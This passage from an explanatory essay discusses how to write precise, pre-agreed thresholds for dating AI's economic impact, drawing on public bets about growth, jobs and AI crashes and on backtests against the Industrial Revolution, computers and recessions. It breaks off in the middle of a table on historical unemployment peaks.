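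The timing of an objection also matters. A critic who said in advance that puzzle games would be insufficient has not changed their standard by repeating the objection afterwards. One who accepted the test beforehand and rejects it after a machine passes should explain what they have since learned about the test and name a result that would change their mind. Others can at least check Marcus's verdict against his ten points.

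Companies can also make the definition of AGI easier to meet. In September 2026 OpenAI's president relied on a looser definition than the one in its charter, and then called AGI a spiritual concept. Huang accepted a definition that a short-lived app could satisfy. Anyone dating AGI by an announcement should therefore save a copy of the definition beforehand and hold both the company and its critics to it.

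## Writing the threshold before the event

Anyone who wants to avoid arguing over whether a marker has been crossed has to decide in advance exactly what will count. People who bet on AI's effects have already had to do this, so their bets are a good source of examples, including examples of mistakes. A complete rule requires seven decisions:

1. which statistic to use, and whose figures;
2. what level it must reach, and compared with what;
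3. how long it must stay there;
4. the deadline;
5. whether AI has to be the cause, and how anyone will tell;
6. what happens if the publisher revises, delays or redefines the figures;
7. who decides when the other six leave room for doubt.

### A bet on explosive growth

In August 2026 the economist Benjamin Moll proposed a bet against explosive growth. The philosopher William MacAskill took the other side, and three more people joined them. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if US real GDP per person rises at least 15% above its previous peak within a year, in any quarter up to the end of 2033. Normal growth is about 2% a year.

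MacAskill's side staked $60,000 and Moll's side $240,000. At these 4:1 odds, MacAskill's side breaks even with a 20% chance of winning, because 0.2 × $240,000 equals 0.8 × $60,000. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) calls the disagreement genuine and sides with Moll.

The rule compares each quarter with the highest figure from any quarter at least a year earlier:

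y(Q) ≥ 1.15 × max y(q), for all q ≤ Q − 4

where y is real GDP per person and Q is the quarter in question. A simpler rule would compare each quarter only with the same quarter a year before, but then a recovery from a slump could win the bet. Suppose GDP per person falls by 12%, from 100 to 88, and rebounds by 16% the next year. It ends at 88 × 1.16, or about 102. The simpler rule would record 16% growth and pay MacAskill, although people would be only 2% richer than before the slump.

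The peak clause can also cause a miss. If a war cut GDP per person from a peak of 100 to 88 and AI then raised it by 25% in a year, it would reach 110. That growth would be extraordinary, but it wouldn't count because 110 is only 10% above the old peak.

MacAskill proposed another clause, which counts only human beings in the population figure. If statisticians counted AI systems as people, output and the population figure could double together, leaving GDP per person unchanged.

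The Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes several estimates of each quarter's growth. The bettors agreed to settle as soon as any estimate shows a qualifying quarter, but if the figure is between 14.5% and 15.5%, they wait for the third estimate. A first estimate of 15.2% would not win the bet if the third estimate were 14.8%. A first estimate of 15.6% would win immediately, even if the bureau later revised it to 14.9%. If no quarter qualifies, Moll's side wins when the bureau first publishes its estimate for the end of 2033.

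The weakest part of the bet's terms is the choice of arbiter. A neutral arbiter will settle any dispute, but the bettors haven't chosen one yet. By the time they need one, each side may know which candidates are likely to favour it.

### Choosing the statistic

A statistic that is easy to check may not measure what the bettors disagree about. Remmelt and Marcus, in *our bet on whether the ai market will crash*, describe a wager on a crash by the end of 2026. (This isn't Gary Marcus, the critic of AI companies.) For the purposes of the bet, a crash means that at least two of these conditions hold:

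- OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $1.6 billion;
- Anthropic's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $400 million;
- Nvidia's data-centre revenue is below $8.5 billion in any quarter before the deadline.

They chose revenue because it is public and verifiable. Requiring two conditions also stops a fraud or a boardroom fight at one company from deciding the bet. But Remmelt, who bet on a crash, thought it would most plausibly reduce investment and leave subscription revenue mostly intact, and the rule would miss a crash of that kind.

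Something like it then happened in 2026, when chip shares crashed but AI companies' revenue kept growing. Anyone who had defined the crash by share prices could have won, but Remmelt's conditions were far from met.

Philip Trammell, a researcher at Epoch AI, explains a less obvious problem with GDP in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (Trammell, 2026). Growth in real consumption, the main part of GDP, is the average growth across products, weighted by each product's share of spending. Suppose AI makes the output of some products grow by 50% a year while everything else grows by 1%. If people spend 20% of their money on the fast-growing products, total consumption grows by 10.8% (0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 1%). But as these products become cheap and plentiful, people may spend a smaller share on them. If the share drops to 5%, total growth drops to about 3.5%, even though the technology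 is improving as fast as before.

Trammell gives books as an example. Anyone can now download unlimited free copies of the *Canterbury Tales*, so readers spend their money on new books, which are still scarce. He concludes that living standards could explode without GDP exploding, or the reverse. GDP growth might therefore not reach a 15% threshold even in a world that everyone living in it would call transformed.

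One way round this is to add a physical measure. Caplan's *Explosive Growth Bet* describes a 2023 bet between Ted Sanders and Matthew Barnett, who expects AI to speed up growth enormously. Barnett wins if either world output or world energy consumption exceeds its previous yearly peak by 30% before 2043. A huge expansion of factories and data centres would probably raise energy use even if it barely showed up in GDP.

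Another way is to let someone correct the official figure. The economist Bryan Caplan has a second bet, with Holden Karnofsky, that depends on whether world output quadruples or halves. Caplan writes in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* that they agreed to judge output "conceptually, as opposed to officially". If AI systems built vast amounts of equipment in space for their own purposes, Caplan would count it, even though no human bought or sold it.

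But Trammell's argument suggests there may be no true figure for Caplan to find. Unless everyone has the same tastes and divides their spending the same way whether rich or poor, total growth depends on the order in which products improve. Two careful judges could therefore reach different totals for the same world without either making a mistake.

### Setting the level

Forecasts help show whether a proposed threshold is too easy or too hard to reach. The most detailed ones for the American economy are in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026.

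They asked for forecasts overall and under three scenarios for AI's abilities in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all of those that take five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and matches their cost and reliability. On average, the economists gave these scenarios probabilities of 39%, 47% and 14%.

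| Economists' median forecast | Overall | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly GDP growth, 2025–2029 | 2.5% | 3.3% |
| Yearly GDP growth, 2045–2049 | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Share of adults working or looking for work, 2050 | 58.3% | 55.0% |

Even if machines can do most things better than people, the typical economist in the survey expects growth of only about 3.5%. The median economist saw a 10% chance that growth in the late 2040s would exceed 7%, and the median AI expert saw the same chance that it would exceed 9.3%. These figures are five-year averages of total GDP growth, so they aren't directly comparable with one exceptional year of growth in GDP per person, but 15% is still far above them.

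A 15% growth threshold could therefore miss a very large change. Karger and colleagues calculate that the American economy would be 25% larger in 2050 under the economists' rapid scenario than under their overall forecast. The economists also expect AI to reduce the labour force by about ten million people. Both could happen without growth coming near 15% in any year.

The level suits the people who made the bet, because MacAskill's side expects something more radical than the economists do. It also matches the growth rate in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario. Dating a smaller change would require a lower level, which ordinary booms would reach more often.

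A cumulative threshold can detect a small acceleration without reacting to every good year. If GDP grows by 3.5% a year instead of 2.5%, it will be about 10% above the slower path after ten years. A rule could specify the slower path in advance and set the threshold 10% above it, but GDP growing at 3.5% would take about a decade to reach that threshold.

The survey is also relevant to choosing which kind of statistic to bet on. The economists and other experts disagreed about the long run mostly because they disagreed about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagreed about how soon it would exist. Two people may therefore agree about AI's abilities in 2030 and still want to bet against each other on GDP.

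For jobs, Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* is a continuously updated benchmark. In October 2026 its median forecasts were that US employment would be 1% above its 2025 level in 2027, 0.5% below it in 2030 and 4% below it in 2035. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), whose projections Metaculus treats as a rough guide to a future with little AI, expects growth of about 3% over the decade, which is about seven points above the Metaculus forecast for 2035.

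According to Metaculus, forecasters in the site's first round expected employment to shrink by 17.2% by 2035 in the most vulnerable occupations and to grow by 4.6% in the least vulnerable. They expected unemployment among new graduates with four-year degrees to double from 6% to 12%.

These medians are levels that the forecasters give roughly an even chance of being reached, such as employment at least 4% lower in 2035. A bet on "20% lower" would mainly test an extreme view. But forecasters have already underestimated how fast AI would develop, so their forecasts shouldn't decide the level alone. It is safer to write several levels for the same statistic, such as falls of 4%, 10% and 20%, and record when each is reached.

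Metaculus chose the occupations in its "most vulnerable" group because they had the worst forecasts for 2035. The list could change as the forecasts do, so anyone who uses the group for a bet should write down the occupations in it.

### Duration and deadline

A rule about the speed of growth can give a different answer from one about total change. Karnofsky wins his bet with Caplan if world output in some year up to 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level, or at most half of it. Quadrupling in 20 years takes growth of about 7.2% a year (1.072²⁰ ≈ 4). If output grew steadily at that rate, Karnofsky would win even though it never grew by 15% in one year. If output instead grew by 15% in one year and by 2% in each of the other 19, it would rise by only about two-thirds.

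Averaging a statistic over a period smooths out brief spikes, but the choice of period matters. In *I bet superforecaster David Manheim 2 k$ that the unemployment rate* (Grilo, 2025), Vasco Grilo bet Manheim that US unemployment would average no more than 8% in 2027. Grilo will give $2,000 to charity if he loses, and Manheim will give $1,000 if Grilo wins.

Suppose unemployment is 4% in January 2027 and rises by equal steps to 12% in December. The average is exactly 8%, so Grilo would win during an employment crisis. A calendar-year average can also split a crisis across two years. If unemployment were 4% until June 2027, 9% for the next 12 months and 4% again afterwards, it would average 6.5% in both 2027 and 2028. A rule that allowed any 12 consecutive months would catch this, but only after a year of high unemployment.

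The deadline can matter more than any of the levels. In February 2026 the writer Freddie deBoer, an AI sceptic, offered the blogger Scott Alexander a $5,000 bet that the economy would stay "normal" for three years. Alexander expects AGI in the early 2030s and thinks profound economic effects might take a few more years. He declined the 2029 deadline but was willing to make the same bet for 2036, according to Precariat Musings' *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off*.

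The economist Arnold Kling takes a similar view in *AI and the Economy*. He gave deBoer about a 60% chance of winning by 2029 but expected many or all of deBoer's limits to be broken within six or eight years, so a three-year bet can't settle their disagreement about the 2030s.

Even a generous deadline may come too soon if companies are slow to adopt AI. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Alexander gives ten years as a naive median for the gap between AGI and its widespread use. Personal computers took about 20 years to spread through most workplaces, but AI has so far spread faster.

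The rule should also specify whether the deadline applies to the event or to the data. DeBoer's conditions have to hold on 14 February 2029, but the BLS publishes its detailed occupational figures only once a year. The newest figures available that day will cover an earlier date, so the bettors would have to choose between using them and waiting for later ones.

### Seventeen conditions for a normal economy

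DeBoer chose economic statistics because he considers terms like AGI too vague to settle an argument. He listed 17 conditions and would have lost if even one of them failed. Manifold's *Will the US economy still be "normal"* lets people bet play money on each condition separately. These were some of its probabilities in April 2026:

| Condition | Chance that it holds |
|---|---|
| The Gini coefficient, a measure of income inequality, is below 0.60 | 92% |
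| Unemployment is at most 18% | 89% |
| The S&P 500 is no more than 60% below or 225% above its February 2026 level | 87% |
| Real GDP is no more than 30% below or 35% above its February 2026 level | 86% |
| Productivity has grown by at most 8% in any year and 20% over three years | 78% |
| No BLS occupational category has lost half its jobs | 71% |

Most of these limits are very loose. GDP could grow by 10% a year for three years, or about 33% in total, and the economy would still count as "normal". Combined employment of software developers, accountants, lawyers, consultants and writers could fall by 45% and stay within the limits. Metaculus forecasters expected employment in the hardest-hit occupations to fall by only 17% over a decade, so deBoer could still win if jobs disappeared far faster than they expected.

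However, all 17 loose conditions are much less likely to hold together than any one of them is to hold alone. If they were independent, the chance of all 17 holding would be the product of their probabilities, about 8%. Even if each had a 99% chance, the chance of all 17 would be only 84% (0.99¹⁷).

The conditions aren't independent, because a normal economy would satisfy nearly all of them and a catastrophe would violate several at once. The chance that all of them hold could therefore be much higher than 8%, but it can't exceed 71%, the chance of the least likely condition. Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* put it at 61% in February. The two sets of prices are from different months, but they suggest that traders expected the conditions mostly to fail together.

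The condition about occupations is the least likely to hold up, mainly because its wording is ambiguous. Manifold users disagreed about whether "occupational category" meant one of the broad groups in the official classification or something narrower. The classification has 23 major groups, but the detailed annual figures cover 830 occupations. If each category had a 0.1% chance of losing half its jobs in three years for ordinary reasons, the chance that at least one would do so is about 2% with 23 categories and 56% with 830 (1 − 0.999⁸³⁰).

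Kling pointed out that deBoer could lose his bet because a tiny occupation shrank from 200,000 jobs to 100,000. Naming the level of occupational classification and a minimum size, such as a million jobs, would prevent this. A bettor who wants to test whether the whole economy has changed should also require several conditions to fail, as Remmelt and Marcus did by requiring two out of three.

### Deciding whether AI was the cause

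DeBoer's conditions don't mention AI, so he could lose the bet because of a war or a pandemic. Some readers thought 18% unemployment was absurdly high. DeBoer replied, in a comment under Kling's article, that unemployment had reached 15% only a few years earlier for reasons unrelated to AI. He found it difficult to choose limits that AI might break but other disasters wouldn't.

A recession can push unemployment to 10%, so a threshold might be set at 18% to exclude recessions. AI could then put one worker in seven out of work without unemployment crossing the threshold.

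Grilo and Manheim also left the cause out of their bet. Manheim expected high unemployment partly because of AI, but also because he was pessimistic about American economic policy and saw a growing chance of recession. If unemployment passes 8%, he will win whichever of these is responsible, so the result will not show whether AI was the cause.

Alexander tried the opposite approach by asking whether AI would produce a visible break in the trend of American GDP, GDP per person, unemployment or productivity by 2028. The break must be clearly larger than ordinary year-to-year variation, and most economists must attribute it directly to AI. He answers traders' questions about two difficult cases in Manifold's *By 2028, will there be a visible break in trend line*.

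The first concerned a bursting AI bubble that damaged the whole economy. Alexander ruled that this wouldn't count, because the damage would come from the AI industry and not directly from AI. The ruling is sensible for dating AI's effects on work, but may be hard to apply. If companies replaced staff with AI during the resulting recession, economists would have to separate the jobs lost to AI from those lost to the recession.

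Another trader asked about a break that was only partly due to AI. Alexander would count it if AI's share would have been visible by itself. Suppose unemployment rose from 4% to 9% and economists blamed AI for three of the five points. A three-point rise would be visible by itself, so the question would resolve as yes. If they blamed AI for only half a point, it would resolve as no.

Requiring a consensus of economists also delays the answer. One trader pointed out that statistics take months to appear and economists need longer to agree on a cause, so the change would probably have to start by the middle of 2027 to count. Another asked what would happen if economists took decades to recognise a break that happened before 2028. The question covers this case only because Alexander promised to judge by the consensus at the time.

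Metaculus uses conditional questions to find out why forecasters expect employment to change. It asks them what will happen to employment if GDP keeps growing, and separately what will happen if AI stops improving. Suppose, using invented figures, that the overall forecast for 2035 is a fall of 4%. If forecasters still predict a fall of 3% when GDP keeps growing, a recession can't be their main reason. If they predict a rise of 2% when AI stops improving, they must expect AI progress to cause most of the decline. These answers can only show what forecasters believe, not what caused a fall in employment once it has happened.

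The other option is to build a comparison into the rule, such as employment in occupations with high exposure to AI against employment in those with low exposure. This gives an answer without waiting for economists to agree, but a gap between the two groups can have many explanations other than AI, as earlier studies of young workers show.

### A strict number or a judge

A numerical rule is easy to apply and hard to manipulate, but the people who write it can't foresee everything. When asked what would happen if there were no reliable unemployment figures, Grilo replied that the published rate would decide the bet even if it was unreliable. Manheim later suggested that if officials stopped collecting the data for political reasons, the two bettors should choose an arbiter or cancel the bet. Grilo was willing to do so if they both agreed that the figures had changed significantly. They had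 this discussion months after making the bet, and a few weeks before a government shutdown stopped the October 2025 survey.

A judge can deal with surprises and qualities that no statistic measures. *AI safety forecasting questions* (2023) proposes a "resolution council", a group willing to make subjective judgements about questions that could not otherwise be settled. It also notes that forecasting sites differ in how much vagueness they allow, with Metaculus seeking explicit and rigorous questions and Manifold accepting almost anything.

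Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI, rely heavily on judges in a bet from December 2024. Brundage wins if AI can do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code and writing books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize. They gave a mutually agreed panel "broad discretion" and as many months as it needs to decide.

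The panel can also count a task that no AI has performed, if one could have done so at modest cost. This prevents delays like the one in Metaculus's AGI question, which requires somebody to test a system on an old video game. But the judges then have to decide what an AI could have done, which leaves much more room for disagreement than watching it try.

Some of the tasks needed tighter wording after publication. The tenth requires AI to translate mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. A revision, made after a mathematician objected to the original wording, limits the task to proofs that build on existing libraries of formal mathematics. It also sets a test of 20 papers, all of which the AI must get right, though the judges still have the final say.

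Caplan judges his own bet with Karnofsky, but the wording gives Karnofsky some protection, because he wins if Caplan finds it merely plausible that output quadrupled or halved. Caplan has also named three substitutes in case either of them dies or becomes incapacitated. Karnofsky still has to trust Caplan to admit a loss, which is easier between two people with reputations to protect than on a public market with thousands of strangers.

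When a judge decides the outcome of a public market, traders are betting partly on how that judge thinks. A trader who knows that Alexander is cautious about claims of causation should assign a lower probability to yes, even if the trader's own view of AI hasn't changed. This makes the price less useful as a forecast of AI's effects.

For most purposes, the best arrangement is a numerical rule with a judge who can intervene only in listed circumstances, such as when a data series ends or its definition changes. A judge with wider powers makes sense when the cause matters more than the number, or when no good statistic exists. In either case, the parties should name the judge before anyone knows who is winning.

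### What the odds show

A side's break-even probability in a bet is its stake divided by the total staked. The table gives this probability for the side that predicts the dramatic outcome.

| Bet | That side's stake | Other side's stake | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% growth in US GDP per person by 2033 | $60,000 | $240,000 | 20% |
| World output quadrupled or halved by 2044 | $1,000 | $5,000 | 17% |
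| US unemployment above 8% in 2027 | $1,000 | $2,000 | 33% |
| AI market crash by the end of 2026 | $5,000 | $25,000 | 17% |
| AI can do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027 | $20,000 | $2,000 | 91% |

Each side of a bet normally thinks the odds favour it, so these figures usually aren't the bettors' own forecasts. Remmelt said his chance of winning was roughly a quarter and Marcus said it was about 4%, while their odds implied 17%. Manheim, however, thought his bet was close to fair and made it mostly to put his pessimism on record.

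Money may also be worth more to the bettors in one outcome than in the other. If AI makes everyone rich, a prize of a few thousand dollars won't matter much. If a dollar is worth half as much to MacAskill's side after explosive growth as it is otherwise, the $240,000 prize is worth only $120,000 to them, and they need a one-in-three chance of winning to justify staking $60,000. Manheim, by contrast, remarked that money would be worth more to him if unemployment was high.

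Bettors can reduce this problem by indexing the stakes. Moll and MacAskill adjust theirs for inflation. In a separate bet on the growth of world output, Barnett and Caplan tied theirs to the S&P 500, because a fixed sum would be trivial by 2043 if Barnett was right. Neither method corrects for how much less an extra dollar matters to someone who is already rich.

### A complete rule

Here is an example of a rule for mass job disruption that makes all seven decisions:

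*AI has caused mass job disruption if two conditions hold over any 12 consecutive months that end by December 2035. First, the average share of Americans aged 25 to 54 who have a job is at least five percentage points below its 2025 average. Second, the percentage change in employment since 2025 is at least ten points worse in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth. The disruption begins in the first of the 12 months.*

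*All figures come from the first published results of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' household survey. If up to two months are missing, the average covers the others. The list of occupations in each fifth is fixed when the parties sign, and later classifications are converted back to it. Three named economists decide what to do if the bureau stops the survey, misses more months or redefines employment.*

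The age range leaves out most students and pensioners, so an ageing population has little effect on the result. The measure counts people with jobs instead of people looking for them, so it also captures job losses among workers who have given up looking. About 80% of Americans in this age group have a job, so a fall of five percentage points would mean roughly one in 16 of those workers no longer had one. That is larger than the 4% fall in total employment that Metaculus forecasters expect by 2035.

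The second condition is needed because a severe recession alone could meet the first. A recession that mainly hit offices might still meet both. Parties who care most about the cause could have the three economists rule on that too, but the decision might take years.

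## Testing a threshold on past technologies and recessions

A rule can settle all seven decisions and still be a bad one. A cheap way to find out is to run it on the past:

1. List the events the rule should catch, using dates that other people chose for other purposes.
2. Apply the rule month by month or year by year, with only the figures that people had at the time.
3. Count the events it catches, the events it misses and the false alarms.
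4. For each event it catches, measure the delay until the crossing became public.

Recessions are good for testing a threshold because the United States has had twelve since 1948 and economists largely accept one set of dates for them. Technologies are harder to use because the standard for transformative AI is the Industrial Revolution, which happened once, and historians disagree about when it began.

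### The Industrial Revolution

The Industrial Revolution is traditionally dated from the 1760s. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) finds that productivity in England started growing around 1600, more than 150 years earlier.

Nobody recorded productivity at the time, so they inferred it from wages and population. When the amount of land is fixed, each extra worker adds less to output, and wages fall as the population grows. In the simplest version of their model,

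w = φ + a − αl

where w is the logarithm of the real wage, l is the logarithm of the number of workers, a is the logarithm of productivity and φ is a constant. The Black Death supplies α, because it killed so many people that little else can have moved wages much between the 1340s and the 1360s. The result is 0.70, which means that halving the workforce raises wages by about 62% (2^0.7 ≈ 1.62). Any further rise in wages then counts as productivity growth. In 1630 wages and population were almost exactly where they had been in 1300, so productivity had hardly changed in more than three centuries. Later in the 17th century, wages were higher than the old relationship predicted, and the gap kept growing.

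The most likely decade for the break is the one beginning in 1600, but the model gives only a 60% chance that the break came before 1640 and 73% that it came before 1680. In the simple version of the model, productivity grows by 4% a decade from 1600 and 19% a decade from 1810. A fuller version, which allows for investment and for coal making land less important, lowers these rates to 2% and 5%. In a draft from March 2023, Bouscasse and colleagues had 3% and 6%, with the faster growth starting in 1770. They fixed the 1810 date in advance rather than estimating it.

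Output gives other dates. Crafts and Mills (2016), in *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth*, fitted a series of straight trends to GDP per person:

| Period | Growth in GDP per person, per year |
|---|---|
| 1270–1663, outside the Black Death | 0.03% |
| 1663–1707 | 0.84% |
| 1707–1822 | 0.27% |
| 1822–1913 | 1.03% |

Someone in 1700 watching for growth of at least 0.5% a year, sustained for 20 years, would have announced a new era, and growth would then have slowed for more than a century. Crafts and Mills chose the break dates by eye, starting from historians' accounts. They cite another study that used the same estimates, extended to 2011, and found breaks in 1582 and 1853. When Crafts and Mills replaced straight trends with a more flexible smoothing method, the differences in growth between periods were never statistically significant.

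Wages rose last. Allen (2021) finds in *Technical change, globalisation and the labour market* that the average British real wage was flat from 1770 to 1840, although output per worker grew. Conversable Economist's *Is the US Economy Having an Engels Pause?* (2019) quotes figures from Allen showing that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Economists call this gap Engels' pause, after Friedrich Engels, who described the condition of English workers in the 1840s.

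They disagree about its cause. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, reports that the rate of profit doubled and that profits took a growing share of national income. Bouscasse and colleagues blame rapid population growth, which held wages down while productivity rose. Crafts (2022), in *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution*, finds that labour's share of income changed little. By his account, wages kept up with productivity when measured against the prices of what workers made, but not against the prices of what they bought.

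Someone could therefore date the Industrial Revolution to 1600 by productivity, to 1663 or 1822 by output, or to 1840 by wages. If AI followed the same pattern, ordinary workers' pay would be the last of these measures to move, perhaps by decades.

The thresholds in current bets do badly on this test. Britain's total GDP never had a trend growth rate much above 2.3% a year in the 19th century, and GDP per person grew at less than half that rate, so a threshold of 15% in a year would have missed the Industrial Revolution. The Black Death left GDP per person 36% higher within about four years, because nearly half the population had died and the survivors had more land each. A threshold of a 30% rise in GDP per person within five years would therefore have counted the Black Death but not the Industrial Revolution.

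A 15% threshold still suits bettors who expect AI to change the economy much faster than steam did. The Industrial Revolution would eventually have passed a threshold for total change, since growth of 1.03% a year doubles output per person in 68 years.

### Computers

In July 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in a book review, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American output per hour had grown by roughly 1.5% a year since 1973, about half the rate of the postwar decades. Growth rose to nearly 3% a year around 1995 and stayed there until about 2004. The delay was 24 years counting from the first commercial microprocessor in 1971, or 14 counting from IBM's personal computer in 1981.

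Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, economists at the Federal Reserve, estimated in 2000 that making and using information technology accounted for about two-thirds of the acceleration. Others doubted that the acceleration reached far beyond computer manufacturing.

A plausible threshold for this case is productivity growth averaging at least 2.5% a year over five years. It would have given a false alarm for much of the 1950s and 1960s, when productivity was growing that fast but few firms owned a computer. When growth jumps from 1.5% to 3%, the five-year average takes more than three years to reach 2.5%, so the threshold would have dated the computer boom to about 1999 at the earliest. Growth fell back to around 1.5% a year after 2004, and the average would have dropped below the threshold while computers were still spreading.

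Part of the delay may come from what statisticians count. Erik Brynjolfsson, who also led the payroll study of young workers, developed this explanation, the "productivity J-curve", with Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson. Suppose a firm's 100 employees make 1,000 units a year. The firm buys computers, and ten employees spend the next year redesigning its procedures around them, so output drops to 900. The new procedures are valuable, but the national accounts mostly ignore them, so measured productivity falls by 10%. A year later, all 100 employees are back to making units and produce 1,150. Productivity now appears to jump by 28%, although it has risen only 15% since the start. Plotted over time, the dip and the rise look like a J.

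They estimate that counting this hidden investment in computers and software would put US total factor productivity in 2017 almost 16% above the official figure. They inferred the investment from how much more investors paid for firms with a lot of computer capital. This is a clever way to value unrecorded investment, but overpriced shares could make the estimate too high.

The dip makes choosing a marker harder, because a technology that will later pay off can produce the same disappointing figures for years as one that doesn't work. Missing a productivity threshold is therefore not proof that AI has failed, at least until firms have had time to reorganise.

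### How economists date recessions

A committee at the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation, dates the start and end of American recessions by identifying the months when economic activity peaked and reached its lowest point. According to NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure*, the committee relies mainly on monthly figures for income, jobs, consumer spending, sales and industrial production, and gives them no fixed weights. A decline should be deep, widespread and lasting, but an extreme result on one of these criteria can make up for a weak result on another. The committee counted the 2020 decline as a recession, though it lasted only two months, because the fall was so large.

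A popular rule of thumb defines a recession as two consecutive quarters of falling GDP. The 2001 recession doesn't meet that definition, because GDP never fell for two quarters in a row.

The committee's dates are reliable because it waits before announcing them. It has not changed a date since it was created in 1978. It has taken 4 to 12 months to announce that a recession had begun, and 8 to 21 months to announce that one had ended. The recessions of 1990–91 and 2020 were over before the committee announced that they had started, and the 2001 recession ended in the same month that the committee announced its start.

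### The Sahm rule

The economist Claudia Sahm designed a faster rule in 2019, when she worked at the Federal Reserve. She wanted the government to send people money automatically at the start of a recession, without waiting for Congress to agree that there was one. Under the rule, a recession has probably begun when

average of the latest three months' unemployment rates − lowest such average in the previous 12 months ≥ 0.50 points

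Sahm explains in *Direct Stimulus Payments to Individuals* that averaging over three months removes much of the random variation in the monthly rate. Measuring a change instead of a level allows for differences in normal unemployment between decades. The rule works because a small rise in unemployment has usually led to a larger one, as firms lose customers and lay off more people.

The table compares the month when unemployment met the rule with the month of the NBER's announcement. The numbers in brackets count the months since the economy's peak.

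| Peak | Sahm rule met | NBER announcement |
|---|---|---|
| January 1980 | April 1980 (3) | June 1980 (5) |
| July 1981 | November 1981 (4) | January 1982 (6) |
| July 1990 | November 1990 (4) | April 1991 (9) |
| March 2001 | June 2001 (3) | November 2001 (8) |
| December 2007 | April 2008 (4) | December 2008 (12) |
| February 2020 | April 2020 (2) | June 2020 (4) |

The rule was four months faster on average, or about three after allowing for the delay in publishing each month's unemployment rate. It is little help in dating the end of a recession. CEIC's *United States Real-time Sahm Rule Recession Indicator* shows a record reading of 9.5 points for June 2020, two months after that recession ended.

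The Congressional Research Service's *The Sahm Rule Trigger* (2024) finds that the rule caught all nine recessions since 1960 by their fourth month. It triggered too early twice, in December 1959 and October 1969, and gave one clear false alarm, in November 1976. Sahm's paper reports no false alarms since 1970, perhaps because she used the unemployment rates as first published.

Catching nine out of nine recessions is limited evidence that the rule is reliable. A rule that catches only three-quarters of recessions would still catch nine in a row about 8% of the time (0.75⁹). Sahm already had data on eight of the nine when she chose the half-point threshold, so only later events test it properly.

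The 2020 recession was an easy test. The next test came in July 2024, when unemployment reached 4.3%. The latest three-month average was 4.13%, which was 0.53 percentage points above the previous year's lowest, 3.60%. The encyclopedia entry *Sahm rule* cites a calculation from less rounded unemployment rates that gives 0.49, just below the threshold.

Sahm herself said that day that she was not concerned the country was already in a recession, according to Daniel (2024), *This recession indicator is flashing red*. GDP was growing, layoffs were lower than before the pandemic, and about a third of the rise in unemployment came from people who had just started or resumed looking for work. Sahm's *Sahm Rule Recession Indicator* shows the indicator back at zero by September 2026. The NBER had still not dated a recession to 2024, and it has never taken more than a year to announce one. If Congress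 had adopted Sahm's plan, which set the first payments at 0.7% of GDP, the false alarm would have triggered roughly $200 billion in spending.

The rule wrongly signalled a recession, but work had become harder to find. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first reported 114,000 new jobs for July 2024, then raised the figure to 144,000. Its *BLS Establishment Survey National Estimates Revised to Incorporate March 2024 Benchmarks* (2025) cut it to 88,000. A year later, another revision removed about 72,000 jobs a month for that period, which would leave July 2024 with roughly 16,000. In *A Year With No Jobs*, published in her newsletter Stay-At-Home Macro, Sahm argues that unemployment had looked out of step with hiring in 2024 mostly because the hiring figures took so long to correct.

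AI could produce the same mixture. If firms stop hiring but don't lay people off, unemployment may rise slowly for years while output grows. A rule built on past recessions was never tested on that pattern.

### Thresholds that come uncrossed

The monthly jobs figure comes from a survey of about 121,000 businesses and government agencies, as Congressional Research Service's *Current Employment Survey Monthly Revisions* explains. Some of them reply late, so the bureau publishes three estimates for each month. Once a year it also corrects the total against tax records that cover nearly all employers. These are the three estimates for some difficult months, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics:

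| Month | First estimate | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | −33,000 | +18,000 | +38,000 |
| June 2025 | +147,000 | +14,000 | −13,000 |
| August 2025 | +22,000 | −4,000 | −26,000 |

Revisions to job estimates would complicate a bet on the first month in which the US loses jobs. The first estimate for September 2017 showed a loss, which would have settled the bet, but a month later it was revised to a gain. The first estimate for June 2025 showed no loss, and one appeared only in a revision two months later.

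Annual corrections can be larger. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *CES Benchmark Announcement* (2026) lowered the number of jobs in March 2025 by 862,000, or 0.5%, compared with an average correction of 0.2% over the previous ten years. Reuters reported that the job gain for 2025 fell from 584,000 to 181,000. A threshold of "fewer than 200,000 new jobs in 2025" would therefore have been met in February 2026 but not in January. By late 2026, newspapers were giving an average gain of 9,700 jobs a month, which implies only about 116,000 for 2025.

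A rule can use the first payroll estimate, which settles a bet quickly but may give the wrong date, or a later one, which takes longer. Or it can require the estimate to pass the threshold by a set margin. Since 2003 the first and third estimates have differed by 51,000 jobs on average, so if a month passes the threshold by only 20,000, a revision could undo the crossing. By contrast, the bureau revises the unemployment rate only once a year, when it updates its seasonal adjustment, according to a note in Sahm's *Real-time Sahm Rule Recession Indicator*.

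### Ten per cent unemployment since 1948

One very simple threshold for mass job loss is a national unemployment rate of 10%. In the current monthly figures, which go back to 1948, the rate has reached that level three times.

| Months at 10% or more | Highest rate | Delay after the economy's peak | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1982 to June 1983 | 10.8% | 14 months | High interest rates, to bring down inflation |
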